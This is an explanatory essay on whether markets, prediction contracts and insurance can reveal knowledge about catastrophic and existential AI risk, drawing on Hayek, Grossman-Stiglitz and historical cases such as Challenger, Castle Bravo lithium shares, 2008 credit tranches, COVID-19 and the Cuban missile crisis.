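# Can markets know about catastrophic risk? Prices, bets and insurance as sources of knowledge about existential danger from AI

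## How prices gather dispersed knowledge, and what they need in order to do it

Economists commonly treat prices from stock exchanges, commodity markets and insurers as a summary of what buyers and sellers know. In the classic statement of this idea, *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that market prices put to use knowledge that no central authority could collect. Opponents of government control over artificial intelligence now rely on his argument, and some commentators treat the prices of financial assets as evidence of what AI is likely to bring, including disaster.

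Markets rarely or never encounter the kinds of disaster discussed here. A tail risk is a very unlikely event with very large losses, such as a great earthquake under a major city. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some risks are both, but an existential risk need not be improbable, and most tail risks are far from existential. The earthquake is a survivable catastrophe because people, courts and money still exist afterward, so insurers can pay claims and traders can collect on contracts. Extinction is the limiting case, in which no one is left to pay or collect. To see whether the argument for markets extends to extinction, it helps to look first at how prices work in the ordinary case.

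### A shortage of tin

Hayek was writing against economists who thought a planning board could rationally direct a whole economy. He granted that if one mind had all the data about resources, techniques and wants, working out the best use of those resources would be pure logic. But no mind ever has all the data. Knowledge is dispersed among many people who each know a piece of it. Much of it concerns local and passing circumstances, and some of the pieces contradict each other. The practical problem is how to make use of it all.

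His example is tin. Suppose a manufacturer somewhere finds a new use for it, or a source of supply disappears. A few people know this directly, and they act on it by buying more tin or looking for other suppliers. This raises the price, so everybody else who uses tin economises. Some of them switch to substitutes, which become scarcer, and the adjustment spreads to the substitutes for those substitutes and to everything made from any of them.

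Most participants never learn what happened. A canning firm needs to know only that tin has become harder to get relative to the other things it could use, and it can learn this from a single number, the price. It doesn't need to know whether a mine closed or a new industry opened, or on which continent. No participant sees the whole market, but each sees a small part that overlaps with what others see. Economists now use the term "information aggregation" for combining many people's separate knowledge into one figure. Hayek thought the adjustments probably never reach the economist's ideal, and that prices do the job less well the more rigid they become.

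The canning firm doesn't need to know why tin is scarce, because it should use less whatever the cause. With hazards, the cause of a price change often matters. A chemical company's share price might fall because it lost a patent case or because insiders know that a storage tank is corroding, and the town next to the plant would badly want to know which. The tin users are also adapting to a scarcity that already exists, so the example doesn't show that prices can forecast rare events.

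Hayek's argument concerns a specific kind of knowledge, which he called knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, a foreman knows which machine is idle, and an estate agent makes a living almost entirely from temporary opportunities. Such knowledge cannot reach a central office as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. He concluded that the person on the spot has to make the decision.

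Hayek treated scientific knowledge, in the sense of general rules, differently. He admitted that "a body of suitably chosen experts may be in the best position" to command the best scientific knowledge available, but he added two qualifications. Relying on experts only moves the difficulty to choosing them, and scientific knowledge is a small part of the knowledge an economy uses. The second qualification is plainly right for a tin market. It is less obviously right for the hazards of AI, since some of the relevant knowledge is general (how training methods give rise to dangerous behaviour) and some is as local as anything in Hayek's essay (what one engineer noticed in one company's test logs last week).

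### Why gathering information has to pay

Financial economics extended the argument from scarce tin to forecasts of the future. Eugene Fama gave the efficient-market claim its standard wording, that "at any time prices fully reflect all available information". If so, an AI company's share price already reflects whatever anybody knows about its prospects, including the risk of a disaster, to the extent that the disaster would hurt its shareholders.

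Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), found a contradiction in the idea that prices reveal all available information when that information costs money to gather. A trader who paid for research would do no better than one who read the price for free, so nobody would pay. But if nobody paid, the price would contain no information and research would be worth paying for, so neither situation can last.

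Their model has a safe asset and a risky one. The return on the risky asset is $u = \theta + \varepsilon$. A trader can observe $\theta$ by paying a cost $c$; nobody can observe $\varepsilon$. Traders who do not pay try to infer $\theta$ from the price, but they cannot do so exactly, because the supply of the asset also varies at random and a high price may mean either good news or short supply. This noise is what allows the informed traders to earn back their costs. As more traders pay for the information, the price follows $\theta$ more closely and the advantage of having paid shrinks, until the informed and the uninformed do equally well. At that point, as long as some traders pay and others do not,

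$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{e^{2ac} - 1}{n}$$

where $\rho^2$ is the squared correlation between the price and $\theta$ (1 if the price reveals it completely, 0 if not at all), $a$ measures how averse traders are to risk, and $n$ is the variance of $\theta$ divided by the variance of $\varepsilon$, in other words how much research can find out compared with what must stay unknown.

When $n = 1$, research can resolve half the uncertainty. In that case, $\rho^2$ is about 0.78 when $ac$ is 0.1 and about 0.18 when $ac$ is 0.3. Above roughly 0.35, no trader finds research worth the money, so the price contains no information about $\theta$. More noise does not change $\rho^2$, because it raises the reward for being informed and draws in enough new informed traders to offset the extra noise.

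Grossman and Stiglitz drew two further conclusions that bear on rare disasters. The first is that markets whose prices reveal nearly all information will be thin, because people with nearly the same beliefs have little reason to trade, and such a market may close if it costs money to run. The second is that there cannot be a separate security for every possible state of the world, because so many prices would reveal all the information and remove the reward for collecting it.

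The model should be applied to catastrophic risk with caution. Its results are proved for one example, and the general versions are conjectures. The example assumes normally distributed returns, which leave very little room for extreme events, so it does not describe catastrophe. The paper also states that it does not cover the social benefits of information. The point about incentives still applies. Research gets into prices to the extent that it rewards the trader who does it, and the trader does not consider its value to everyone else.

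### Five conditions

The tin example and the reply to Fama together imply that several conditions must hold before a price can convey knowledge about a risk.

1. Someone holds the relevant knowledge.
2. That person can profit by trading on it.
3. The payment arrives in a world where money is of use.
4. Where people read an asset's price as a signal of harm, the harm touches the payoff of whoever holds the asset.
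5. Outcomes expose wrong prices.

The simplest example is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract that pays one dollar if a certain dam fails this year trades at 2 cents, which people read as a chance of about 2%. An engineer who has found cracks in the dam thinks the chance is 10%. She expects a contract that costs 2 cents to pay 10 cents on average, so she keeps buying, which pushes the price up. The price now reflects what she knows, even though she hasn't told anyone about the cracks.

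If no one had inspected the dam, the trading would only have averaged guesses. If the inspector's employer forbids her to trade, her findings stay out of the price, and if the market is too small for her winnings to cover the cost of an inspection, the inspection won't happen. The winnings also have to be worth having. If the flood killed her, her heirs could still spend the money, but a flood that killed everyone would leave nobody to spend it.

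Traders also need to find out who was right. At settlement, when someone declares the outcome and the contract pays, the dam has either failed or held. We can learn little from one dam about whether 2% or 10% was the better estimate. Over hundreds of dams we can tell, because about one in fifty of those priced at 2 cents should fail, and traders who keep getting it wrong lose money until they learn or leave.

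The condition about the holder's payoff is there for ordinary assets, such as shares, which nobody designed as bets on disaster. Say a company owns the dam. Its shares are worth $E$ if the dam is certain to hold. A failure, with probability $p$, would cost the company $D$ in lost property and do harm $L$ to people downstream, of which the company would have to pay a fraction $s$. Leaving aside discounting and any premium for risk, the shares are worth about

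$$E - p\,(D + sL)$$

Let $D$ be $50 million and $L$ be $5 billion, and let the chance of failure rise from 2% to 10%. If the company would pay for all the harm, its value falls by $404 million. If it would pay for none, its value falls by $4 million, and the share price is the same whether ten or ten thousand people live below the dam. In the second case, the harm downstream is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. Economists class externalities as market failures, along with information asymmetries and public goods. *Governing Hyperobjects*, a paper on the economics of AI regulation, lists taxes, subsidies, liability and rules set in advance as the conventional remedies.

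These conditions can be met in part. The share price of a company that would pay for a tenth of the damage contains some information about the danger, and a market with few informed traders may still be more accurate than a guess.

### The argument in the dispute over AI

The best-known appeal to Hayek from within the technology industry is in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). He writes that Hayek's "Knowledge Problem" "overwhelms any centralized economic system", because the people at the edges, closest to the buyer, have the real information and those at the centre know nothing. That passage is about economic planning, but elsewhere in the manifesto Andreessen argues that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and he lists "existential risk" among the names used for what he calls a decades-long campaign of demoralisation. He mostly leaves readers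 to apply the argument about planning to AI safety themselves.

The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind*, an essay written as President Trump was preparing an order to override state AI laws, rejects the premise that a central authority can foresee the risks of a new technology better than "the distributed knowledge of millions of actors operating within a free market". In the essay's account, when an AI product misleads or harms somebody, users complain or leave, and the company fixes the fault or loses business. Courts deal with new kinds of harm. The essay argues that this process draws on billions of queries and corrections, far more data than an oversight board could gather.

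The mechanism includes complaints, reputation and lawsuits as well as prices. It depends on errors becoming visible quickly and on the company and its customers surviving to respond. The essay also accepts that regulation is justified where people use AI as a weapon of war or modify it for crime, though this exception does not obviously follow from its argument. It says that governments regulated nuclear weapons successfully for three-quarters of a century.

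*Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* (2026), by Jeffrey Depp, presents a more philosophical version. According to a summary by the Committee for Justice, the American advocacy group where Depp is a lawyer, he argues that uncertainty about AI is a permanent feature of innovation, which better data or forecasting will not remove. Few experts foresaw what people would do with the internet or the smartphone, so he thinks regulators should leave room for decentralised experiment, but not abandon rules altogether. He is blunter in the article's opening, on the website of the International Center for Law & Economics, where he answers that government cannot regulate AI effectively. His other essay on the subject is titled *Only Markets Can Regulate AI*.

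The difficulty with this version is that where ignorance is permanent, traders share it, and a market has no dispersed knowledge to gather. The case then has to rest on trial and error, which is a good way to learn from mistakes small enough to recover from.

Academic writers use Hayek in the same dispute. *The fatal conceit of regulating artificial intelligence* (2025), a journal article, uses his theory of spontaneous order to argue against *Harms of AI*, an essay in which the economist Daron Acemoglu calls for broad state regulation. Acemoglu (2023) thinks Hayek's arguments, remembered as an attack on central planning, are best understood as a broader call for decentralisation. On that reading, they can also count against concentration within the AI industry. Cafe Hayek (2026), an economics blog, reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* report in which the AI company Thinking Machines cites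 Hayek to argue that gathering everyone's knowledge for one central intelligence to use would meet the same obstacle as central planning.

A second group of writers focuses on what prices already show rather than on who should make the rules. The Japan Times' *What the markets really think about AI* (2025) argues that a coming transformation of the economy should appear in asset prices, and so compares predictions of abundance and doom with the judgement of investors who have money at stake. The economist Tyler Cowen goes further in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026). He says that people who fear an AI catastrophe should buy put options, contracts that give the right to sell an asset at a fixed price and so gain value when its market price collapses, and that five or ten thousand dollars a year would be enough. Few of them buy any, which suggests to him that deep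 down they do not expect things to go so badly.

Cowen was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to enrich the economy, which would make betting against shares a terrible idea. Chivers said the remaining danger is that AI kills everyone, which would make such a bet pointless. Cowen replied that many of the bad scenarios pass through stages of great alarm, when put options would pay out well before anyone died. Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, adds that the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia. That advice is consistent with Chivers's position, but people who do not fear a crash would give it too, so it does little to settle the matter.

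### The counter-argument

One can accept everything Hayek said about tin and still deny that it applies to extinction. The price of tin reflects what people know because those who know something gain by trading on it, their trades move the price, and others respond to the change. Knowledge affects prices only through such trades, so when nobody has a reason to trade on a fact, the price is the same as it would be if the fact were false.

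The argument's next premise is that this process needs the five conditions above to work for a risk, and it then claims that extinction violates nearly all of them. Someone may well hold relevant knowledge. But a trader who correctly foresees extinction, and holds a contract that pays when it happens, collects nothing she can spend. She therefore cannot profit from being right, and has no financial reason to pay for the research that would tell her. Most of the loss would fall on people who own no shares in any AI company and on people not yet born, so most of the harm is missing from the payoffs of the traders who set the share price. Traders who ignore the danger also never lose money for it. As long as anyone is alive to check the record, extinction has not happened, and the traders who ignored it have the better record.

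If these premises hold, markets would look about equally calm whether the danger were tiny or large. The argument that prices gather dispersed knowledge would then fail for extinction, even if it is strong for commodities such as tin.

This conclusion is only about knowledge and does not address other objections to central control. The Daily Economy, for example, draws on the historian Robert Higgs to argue that investors retreat when they cannot predict the next rule, and it warns that regulation protects large incumbents from small competitors. A reader could accept the whole counter-argument and still oppose AI regulation on those grounds.

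Defenders of markets have three possible replies. First, Cowen's stages of alarm challenge the claim that payment always comes too late. If survivable disasters usually precede extinction, traders can profit from those, and prices may indirectly carry knowledge about extinction. Second, the visible product failures in The Daily Economy's account would also expose wrong prices early, provided that the fatal error resembles the small ones. Third, Depp's position suggests that regulators know no better. Hayek lends this reply some support, because he compared systems by how fully each would use existing knowledge. By that standard, a market that carries no knowledge of extinction is worse only than an institution that carries some, and Hayek's admission about suitably chosen experts leaves open that such an institution could exist.

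## What markets have known about disasters that people survived

Tyler Cowen's reply in the dispute over put options assumes that disasters short of extinction would come first and that traders could profit from them. Past disasters provide some evidence of how well prices reflect knowledge of such events. Traders can work out what happened after an accident and who will pay for it, but pricing the hazard beforehand is a different ability. The best-known successes came after accidents, while anyone who wants to leave a danger to markets needs them to price it well in advance.

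### A rocket and a bomb

The space shuttle Challenger exploded soon after launch on 28 January 1986. That day, shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, fell far more than those of the other main contractors. A presidential commission took until June to report that the boosters' O-ring seals had caused the accident by losing their resilience in the cold.

Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, reconstructed that day's trading from records of individual trades.

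| Company | Role in the shuttle | Lowest price soon after the crash | Change by the close | Share of sales to NASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed | ground support | −5.1% | −2.1% | 8.5% |
| Martin Marietta | external fuel tank | −8.5% | −3.3% | 11.0% |
| Rockwell | shuttle and main engines | −6.1% | −2.5% | 11.9% |
| Morton Thiokol | booster rockets | trading halted; −6.0% at first trade after the halt | −11.9% | 18.2% |

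So many people wanted to sell Thiokol that the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading in it from 11:52 to 12:44. By the close, the other three companies had regained more than half of their losses, while Thiokol kept falling. Its fall was more than six times the standard deviation of its daily returns over the previous three months.

*Efficient markets and Challenger* (2016), a sceptical blog post, suggests that Thiokol's shares may have fallen further than the other contractors' simply because the company depended more on NASA. Maloney and Mulherin tested this with sales figures from *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency* (Frederick, Blose and colleagues, 1996). If investors had feared only a delay to the shuttle programme, Thiokol's shares should have fallen by about 4.5%. This estimate is crude, because it assumes that losses rise in proportion to sales, but it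 leaves more than seven percentage points of the fall unexplained. A bigger reservation is that this was one accident with four suspects, so a blind guess had a one in four chance of being right.

They also argue that the fall was about the right size. Thiokol lost $200 million in market value that day, and they estimate that the accident later cost it about as much. The match is looser than it looks, because about $150 million of the later losses is forgone profit, at an assumed margin of 10%, on a NASA contract that Thiokol dropped out of bidding for.

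Nobody knows how the information reached the price. Company insiders reported no sales that day, though junior managers and engineers did not have to report theirs. Together, everyone who sold Thiokol shares before the halt avoided about $114,000 in losses. A trader who bought the three innocent companies on the way down and sold at the close would have made 0.53%, less than the Dow Jones index gained that day. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, rewards this small would not pay for much research, but engineers had already done the research as part of their jobs.

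NASA had expressed concern about the seals as early as 1982. Three months before the launch, Thiokol asked a meeting of automotive engineers for help with them, and on the morning of the launch its own engineers recommended a postponement. Yet Thiokol's shares had drifted upward over those three months, and the day before the launch analysts at one brokerage were bullish on the company.

The engineers' worry could stay out of the price because it implied only a small change in the value of the shares. The accident cost shareholders about 12%. An engineer who thought the cold had added five percentage points to the chance of an explosion should therefore have valued the shares about 0.6% lower, a third of the standard deviation of their daily returns. Even if she was right, selling would have been a poor bet. The astronauts' deaths accounted for little of the shareholders' loss, since Thiokol's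 settlements with their families came to $7 million.

The other famous case dates from the early 1950s, when economists at RAND, an American research organisation that worked on nuclear weapons, wanted to know which metal was essential to the new hydrogen bomb. This was a military secret, and their engineering colleagues refused to tell them. One of the economists, Armen Alchian, looked up the companies that produced the candidate metals and followed their share prices. Only Lithium Corporation of America's shares were rising, and he correctly concluded that the metal was lithium. He circulated a memorandum called "The Stock Market Speaks", which RAND promptly suppressed.

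The memorandum is lost. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, repeated the exercise with prices from old newspapers, which show a smaller rise before the test than Alchian remembered. He recalled the price rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, before the test. The newspapers show a low of $3.50 in September 1953 and $5.125 at the end of the year. The price reached $13 only in late March 1954, three weeks after Castle Bravo, the first American test of a lithium-fuelled hydrogen bomb. Over 1954 the shares rose 461%, against 43% for the Dow Jones and a little over 60% for each of three other metal producers.

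Newhard sees this as private knowledge slowly spreading into a price, as Hayek described. But some of that knowledge was already in print. *Popular Science* had speculated in 1952 that lithium might be used in hydrogen bombs, and the *Wall Street Journal* called it the key to a new top-secret bomb a month before the test. Lithium was also selling well for use in greases and ceramics. In November 1953, Lithium Corporation reported nine-month profits almost seven times those of the year before.

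Alchian got the right answer from fairly weak evidence. Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, examined his inference with an event study, which compares a share's actual returns with those expected from its ordinary behaviour. With January to July 1953 as the baseline, Lithium Corporation's gains became statistically significant in mid-November, shortly before the profit report. If the baseline ends a month earlier, the gains no longer reach the usual 5% level of significance. If it also includes most of 1954, they are generally insignificant until the end of March, after the bomb test.

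The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force and dropped fallout on American servicemen, islanders and Japanese fishermen. Lithium Corporation's shares rose 28% that month. The price reflected demand for lithium, and an arms race was good for business. Anyone who used the shares to measure the danger from hydrogen bombs would have wrongly concluded that the danger had fallen.

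### Warm months and hurricanes

To see traders price a hazard in advance, it helps to start with a mild one. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange offers monthly futures on the temperature in particular American cities. The summer contracts pay according to cooling degree days, a measure of how much air conditioning people need:

$$\text{CDD} = \sum_{d} \max(0,\; T_d - 65)$$

Here $T_d$ is the average temperature on day $d$ in degrees Fahrenheit, and the sum runs over the days of the month. Winter contracts use heating degree days, which add up how far each day's average temperature falls below 65. Someone who buys a city's July contract makes money if July is hotter than the price implied, so the price shows roughly how hot traders expect the month to be.

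In *Market expectations of a warming climate*, Schlenker and Taylor (2021) compared these prices with climate models and weather-station records for eight cities from 2001 to 2020. The prices moved with the warming trend at about the rate the models projected, except in February in the northeastern United States. There, traders allowed for cooling caused by the polar vortex, an effect that scientists had found recently and the older models did not include. Where local station trends and model projections differed, the prices were closer to the models.

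Schlenker and Taylor take this as a sign that traders follow the science more than recent weather. If so, traders did well to use published science, but the knowledge in these prices was largely that of experts, rather than the dispersed knowledge central to Hayek's argument. BloombergQuint's *Markets Don't Buy Republican Skepticism on Climate Change* points out that the study used prices from only 10 to 30 days in advance. These prices show that traders recognised warming as it happened, but reveal very little about what they think of the most extreme long-term scenarios.

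Catastrophe bonds come closer to pricing a disaster. Suppose a Florida insurer fears a hurricane that would cost more than it could comfortably pay. It sets up a separate company, which sells investors bonds that usually last about three years and keeps their money in safe short-term assets. Investors receive the interest on those assets plus a premium from the insurer. If no qualifying hurricane strikes, they get their money back. If one does, the insurer keeps some or all of it. The contract defines the trigger in advance, such as the insurer's own losses, the whole industry's losses or a measured wind speed. Because the money is already in the account, the insurer does not have to rely on investors being able to pay after a hurricane.

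Before the sale, a specialist firm simulates many thousands of years of storms to estimate the expected loss, which is the average share of the bond that investors will lose per year. The premium is always higher than this because few investors would take the risk merely to break even. In the World Bank study *Catastrophe Risk Pricing* (2008), Morton Lane and Olivier Mahul examined about 250 bonds and put the long-run average premium at 2.69 times the expected loss. At that ratio, a bond with an expected loss of 2% a year would pay a premium of about 5.4%. Anyone who mistook the premium for the expected loss would put the loss at nearly three times the modellers' estimate.

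The multiple also moves for reasons unrelated to future weather. After Hurricane Ian hit Florida in September 2022, investors wanted much higher premiums for bonds with similar modelled risks, mainly because they had lost money and had less left to invest. The reinsurer Swiss Re's index of catastrophe bonds then returned almost 20% in 2023 and about 17% in 2024, of which roughly five points each year was ordinary interest. Premiums had narrowed again by 2025. A rise in the premium may therefore reflect a shortage of willing investors, a greater danger, or both, and telling which requires the separate estimate of expected loss.

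### Credit before 2008

In the years before 2008, investors held another kind of catastrophe bond without thinking of it as one. Banks pooled mortgages and other loans and sold claims on the pool in layers, called tranches. The senior tranche lost money only after losses had wiped out the junior tranche, and credit-rating agencies usually gave the senior tranche their top grade.

The economists Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford explain the weakness of this design in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009) with a pool of two loans. Each loan has a 10% chance of default, and the senior tranche loses only if both default. The chance of that is 1% if the defaults are independent, but 10% if the loans always default together. The safety of the senior tranche therefore depends on how closely the loans are linked. Estimating that link for mortgages required knowing what would happen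 if house prices fell across the whole country, and the United States had not had a fall on that scale since the 1930s.

*Economic Catastrophe Bonds* (2009), by the same three economists, asks whether investors were at least paid for this risk. They use state prices, each of which is today's price of one dollar paid only if a particular future comes about. A dollar is worth more in a depression than in a boom because people need it more. A bond that defaults only in depressions should therefore pay more interest than one that defaults equally often but at random. The economists took the price of protection against a collapse in share prices from long-dated stock options and used it to value senior tranches. The tranches paid far less than other investments that would lose money in the same conditions. The economists suggest that buyers looked at the rating, which measured how likely a default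 was but not whether it would come in a depression.

Pierre Collin-Dufresne, Robert Goldstein and Fan Yang disputed this in 2012. They found that options and tranches were priced consistently when the model also had to fit the interest paid on shorter-term credit. Even if they are right, the options and credit markets may both have underestimated the risk. *The Global Financial Crisis and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, an essay written after the crash, observes that large price rises followed by large falls have occurred throughout the recorded history of organised markets.

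The episode is uncomfortable for defenders of markets because it met so many of the five conditions. Investors stood to lose their own money. Courts still worked when the contracts paid out, and traders who bet against mortgage securities made fortunes. But investors lacked experience of the event that mattered.

### January and February 2020

The Chinese government locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later. The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, fell by about 3% in the second half of January. It then recovered and closed at a record high on 19 February. By 23 March it had fallen 34% from that high.

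Some traders were reacting to the outbreak while the index was still calm. Stefano Ramelli and Alexander Wagner, in *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19* (2020), found that shares in American companies with close ties to China did worse than others from late January. Traders had quickly worked out which companies an outbreak in China would hurt, but they were much slower to allow for an outbreak everywhere else.

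Judging how wrong the markets were is harder than it looks. If a pandemic would cut the index by a third, a 10% chance of one justifies a fall of only about 3%, which is close to January's actual fall. The SARS outbreak of 2003 had ended without a pandemic, so a low estimate in January was not absurd. The record high in February is harder to defend, because by then the virus had been found in more than twenty countries.

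The S&P 500 was back at a record high by 18 August 2020, when about 170,000 Americans had died. Government support, low interest rates and the success of technology companies had restored the expected profits of the largest firms. Even a trader who foresaw the whole pandemic in January might reasonably have marked shares down only a little, because the index measures damage to company profits and most of the harm from COVID-19 fell elsewhere.

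In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds meant to pay poor countries in a pandemic. Their terms required twelve weeks of data from the start of an outbreak, minimum numbers of deaths, and evidence of continuing spread. The payout of roughly $196 million, including linked contracts, came in April 2020, when COVID-19 was already established in most of the world. Strict triggers reassure investors and simplify settlement, but here they also delayed the help.

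### October 1962

On the evening of 22 October 1962, President Kennedy told Americans that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba. The next day American shares fell by 2.63%. Government bond yields barely moved, and Mexican shares rose. American shares had fallen by 6.95% on one day that May, for reasons nobody has properly explained. Within a week of Kennedy's speech, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had agreed to withdraw the missiles.

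Shares ended the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis about where they began, and Christensen (2014), in *The Cuban missile crisis never happened*, takes this as a reason to doubt the history books. According to the summary in FEE's *Can You Short the Apocalypse?* (2017), he argues that investors had worked out that mutual deterrence made war much less likely than most people thought.

Burdekin and Siklos (2022), in *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, find more of a reaction than the headline figures show. When they looked separately at the worst 1% of daily returns in the United States, Canada and Mexico, they found that greater uncertainty in the American market went with significantly lower returns in all three countries. They measure uncertainty by how much of the recent variation in returns came from unusually large moves. This is good evidence that the crisis unsettled traders,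 but it does not show how likely they thought war was. Burdekin and Siklos concede that the overall moves do not seem to match the danger.

The alternative explanation is that selling was pointless, as Chivers said of bets on extinction, because cash would also be worthless after a bad enough war. The historian Niall Ferguson has suggested something like this, and Burdekin and Siklos make a similar point about short selling, the usual way to profit from a fall in prices.

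A small calculation shows what is at stake between the two explanations. Let $V$ be the value of a share if there is no war, and $p$ the chance of war. Suppose that after a war cash keeps a fraction $c$ of its purchasing power and the share keeps a fraction $s$ of its real value. A trader who cares only about the average outcome will be indifferent between the share and its price in cash when

$$P = V\,\frac{1 - p + ps}{1 - p + pc}$$

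If war would make shares worthless and leave cash intact ($s = 0$, $c = 1$), the price falls by $p$, so a drop of 2.63% implies a 2.63% chance of war. If war would halve the value of cash and cut shares to a quarter ($c = 0.5$, $s = 0.25$), the same drop implies a chance of about 10%. If war would leave both worthless, as extinction would, the price equals $V$ whatever $p$ is. The fall on 23 October is therefore compatible with very different beliefs about the danger.

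Finer (2021), in *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?*, tested the explanation that selling was pointless. If traders had thought that nothing would matter after a nuclear war, they would have had no reason to care where a company was located. But the government's war planners and the public expected Soviet missiles to hit the largest cities first. Finer located the headquarters of 601 listed companies and compared the returns of those in the ten most populous urban areas with the rest, controlling for industry and the usual drivers of share returns. On the day after Kennedy's address, the big-city companies returned 0.73 percentage points less than the others. Among larger companies, the gap was 0.99 points. When Finer assigned companies to cities at random, gaps of that size rarely appeared.

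So at least some traders were pricing in a war that would leave shares worth owning. This fits the opinion polls of the time. In a 1963 survey, most Americans thought the country could recover from a nuclear war, although most also thought their own chance of surviving one was no better than even.

The polls fit less well with the idea that investors thought war very unlikely. In tense periods of the Cold War, almost half of Americans expected another world war within five years, and most thought it would involve nuclear weapons. Finer uses such surveys to derive a 9% chance that a crisis of this kind would end in nuclear war. He then calculates how risk-averse investors must have been if they held that belief and prices still fell so little. Economists usually put the coefficient of risk aversion between 2 and 5. Finer's result is just under 2 if war would have halved survivors' consumption,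 and about 1.4 if it would have cut consumption by 90%. Either investors underreacted, or they were less risk-averse than economists normally assume, or they held different beliefs from the people who answered polls.

Neither explanation of the calm is enough by itself. Finer's comparison between cities rules out the view that every trader thought selling was pointless, while his model casts doubt on the view that prices simply reflected a low and well-judged risk. A war could also be so destructive that location made no difference. The comparison can't show how likely traders thought such a war was, because the gap between cities would look the same either way.

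Other evidence suggests that investors were slow to price in national ruin even when money remained useful. Around 1940, when France and Poland faced the loss of their sovereignty, their main share indices fell by less than 25% from earlier peaks, according to research cited by Burdekin and Siklos. The Economist's *Investors ignore world-changing events such as war, missile crisis, nuclear meltdown* revisits a 1988 paper in which David Cutler, James Poterba and Larry Summers studied almost five decades of dramatic news, from Pearl Harbor to Chernobyl, and found mostly modest movements in share prices.

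Traders in 1962 also could not have known much of what would have justified alarm, because the people who knew it were Soviet officers who did not trade in New York. American intelligence estimated that there were 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba when there were 43,000, and did not know that they had tactical nuclear weapons. A Soviet submarine captain who thought he was under attack ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo.

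The peaceful ending also didn't show that the calm was justified, because we can learn little about the odds from one crisis. Econlib (2017) warns against taking comfort from small market reactions to a risk of apocalypse, because if the world keeps taking small risks, one of them will eventually end in disaster. If fifty crises each carried a 1% chance of nuclear war, the chance of at least one leading to war would be about 40%.

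### Repetition, exposure and settlement

The cases differ in how often traders had seen the hazard before, whether the loss reached them, and when they found out who was right.

| Case | Earlier experience of the hazard | Loss or gain that reached traders | When the outcome was known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | 24 earlier shuttle flights, none lost | the contractors' lost business | within months |
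| Lithium | none with this fuel | profits from sales of the metal | over the following years |
| Weather futures | every month for two decades | the full value of the contract | at the end of each month |
| Catastrophe bonds | a storm season every year | the money in the bond | within about three years |
| Credit tranches | no comparable housing slump since the 1930s | the money in the tranche | 2007 to 2009 |
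| COVID-19 | smaller outbreaks such as SARS | lost company profits | within weeks |
| Nuclear war, 1962 | none | losses in a war that investors survived | never |

Traders priced a hazard well in advance in only two of these cases, the weather futures and, with a large allowance for the premium, the catastrophe bonds. Both have exposure, settlement and repetition, but the estimates of the hazard itself came mostly from scientists and modellers. Exposure and settlement were not enough in the credit tranches, which lacked repetition.

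Repetition seems to matter less when traders are working out what has just happened. Traders had never seen a shuttle explode, but they had often seen companies lose contracts, and they only had to decide which of four companies would lose the most.

For long stretches before a rare disaster, markets reward traders who ignore the risk. A trader who ignores a disaster that comes once in fifty years will usually look right for decades. She can charge less for protection than a careful competitor, take the competitor's customers, and retire before the disaster happens.

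## Why a contract on human extinction has no informative price

In the calculation for October 1962, the chance of war no longer affected the share price if war would leave shares and cash equally worthless. Traders on the New York Stock Exchange had a version of this idea. Art Cashin, who worked on its floor for decades, liked to tell how, as a young man, he ran into a bar with a rumour that the missiles were flying. He had failed to place even a $100 bet that prices would fall. As Today in the Markets retells it, a man at the bar told him to buy on such a rumour, because "the trade will never clear" if it proves true.

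A buyer who follows this advice profits if the rumour is false, and if it is true, she loses only money she could never have spent. We can use a little economics to turn the joke's reasoning into a proof about extinction.

### A dollar in one particular future

A state price is the amount a trader would pay today for a dollar received only in one particular future. Coval, Jurek and Stafford used state prices to value tranches of corporate credit risk.

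Let $u(c)$ be the satisfaction she gets from spending $c$, and $u'(c)$ the extra satisfaction from one more dollar. The extra dollar matters less the more she already spends. If she pays $q$ today, she gives up $q\,u'(c_{\text{today}})$. In return she may receive a dollar worth $u'(c_{\text{future}})$ to her. It comes only with probability $\pi$, and it comes later, so she multiplies its value by $\pi$ and by a factor $\beta$, usually a little below 1, that measures her patience. She will buy as long as the gain exceeds the sacrifice, and the most she will pay is the price at which the two are equal:

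$$q = \beta\,\pi\,\frac{u'(c_{\text{future}})}{u'(c_{\text{today}})}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.95 and the coefficient of risk aversion is 2, which makes $u'(c)$ proportional to $1/c^2$. If a depression would halve her spending, a dollar would then be worth four times as much to her as a dollar today. With a 5% chance of depression, she would pay 19 cents for a contract on it. She would pay only 3 cents for a contract on an equally likely boom that would raise her spending by a quarter. Neither price equals the probability, but the price of the first contract doubles if the chance of depression doubles, so someone who knows roughly how bad the depression would be can infer its chance from the price.

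After extinction, nobody is spending anything, and Chen (2026) writes in the preface to *Hedging the Singularity* that consumption is then better modelled as undefined than as zero. Setting $c_{\text{future}}$ to zero makes $1/c^2$ infinite, so the formula gives an infinite price for a dollar that nobody can use. The paper runs into this problem. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write all of it except the preface, where he lists this among their minor mathematical errors.

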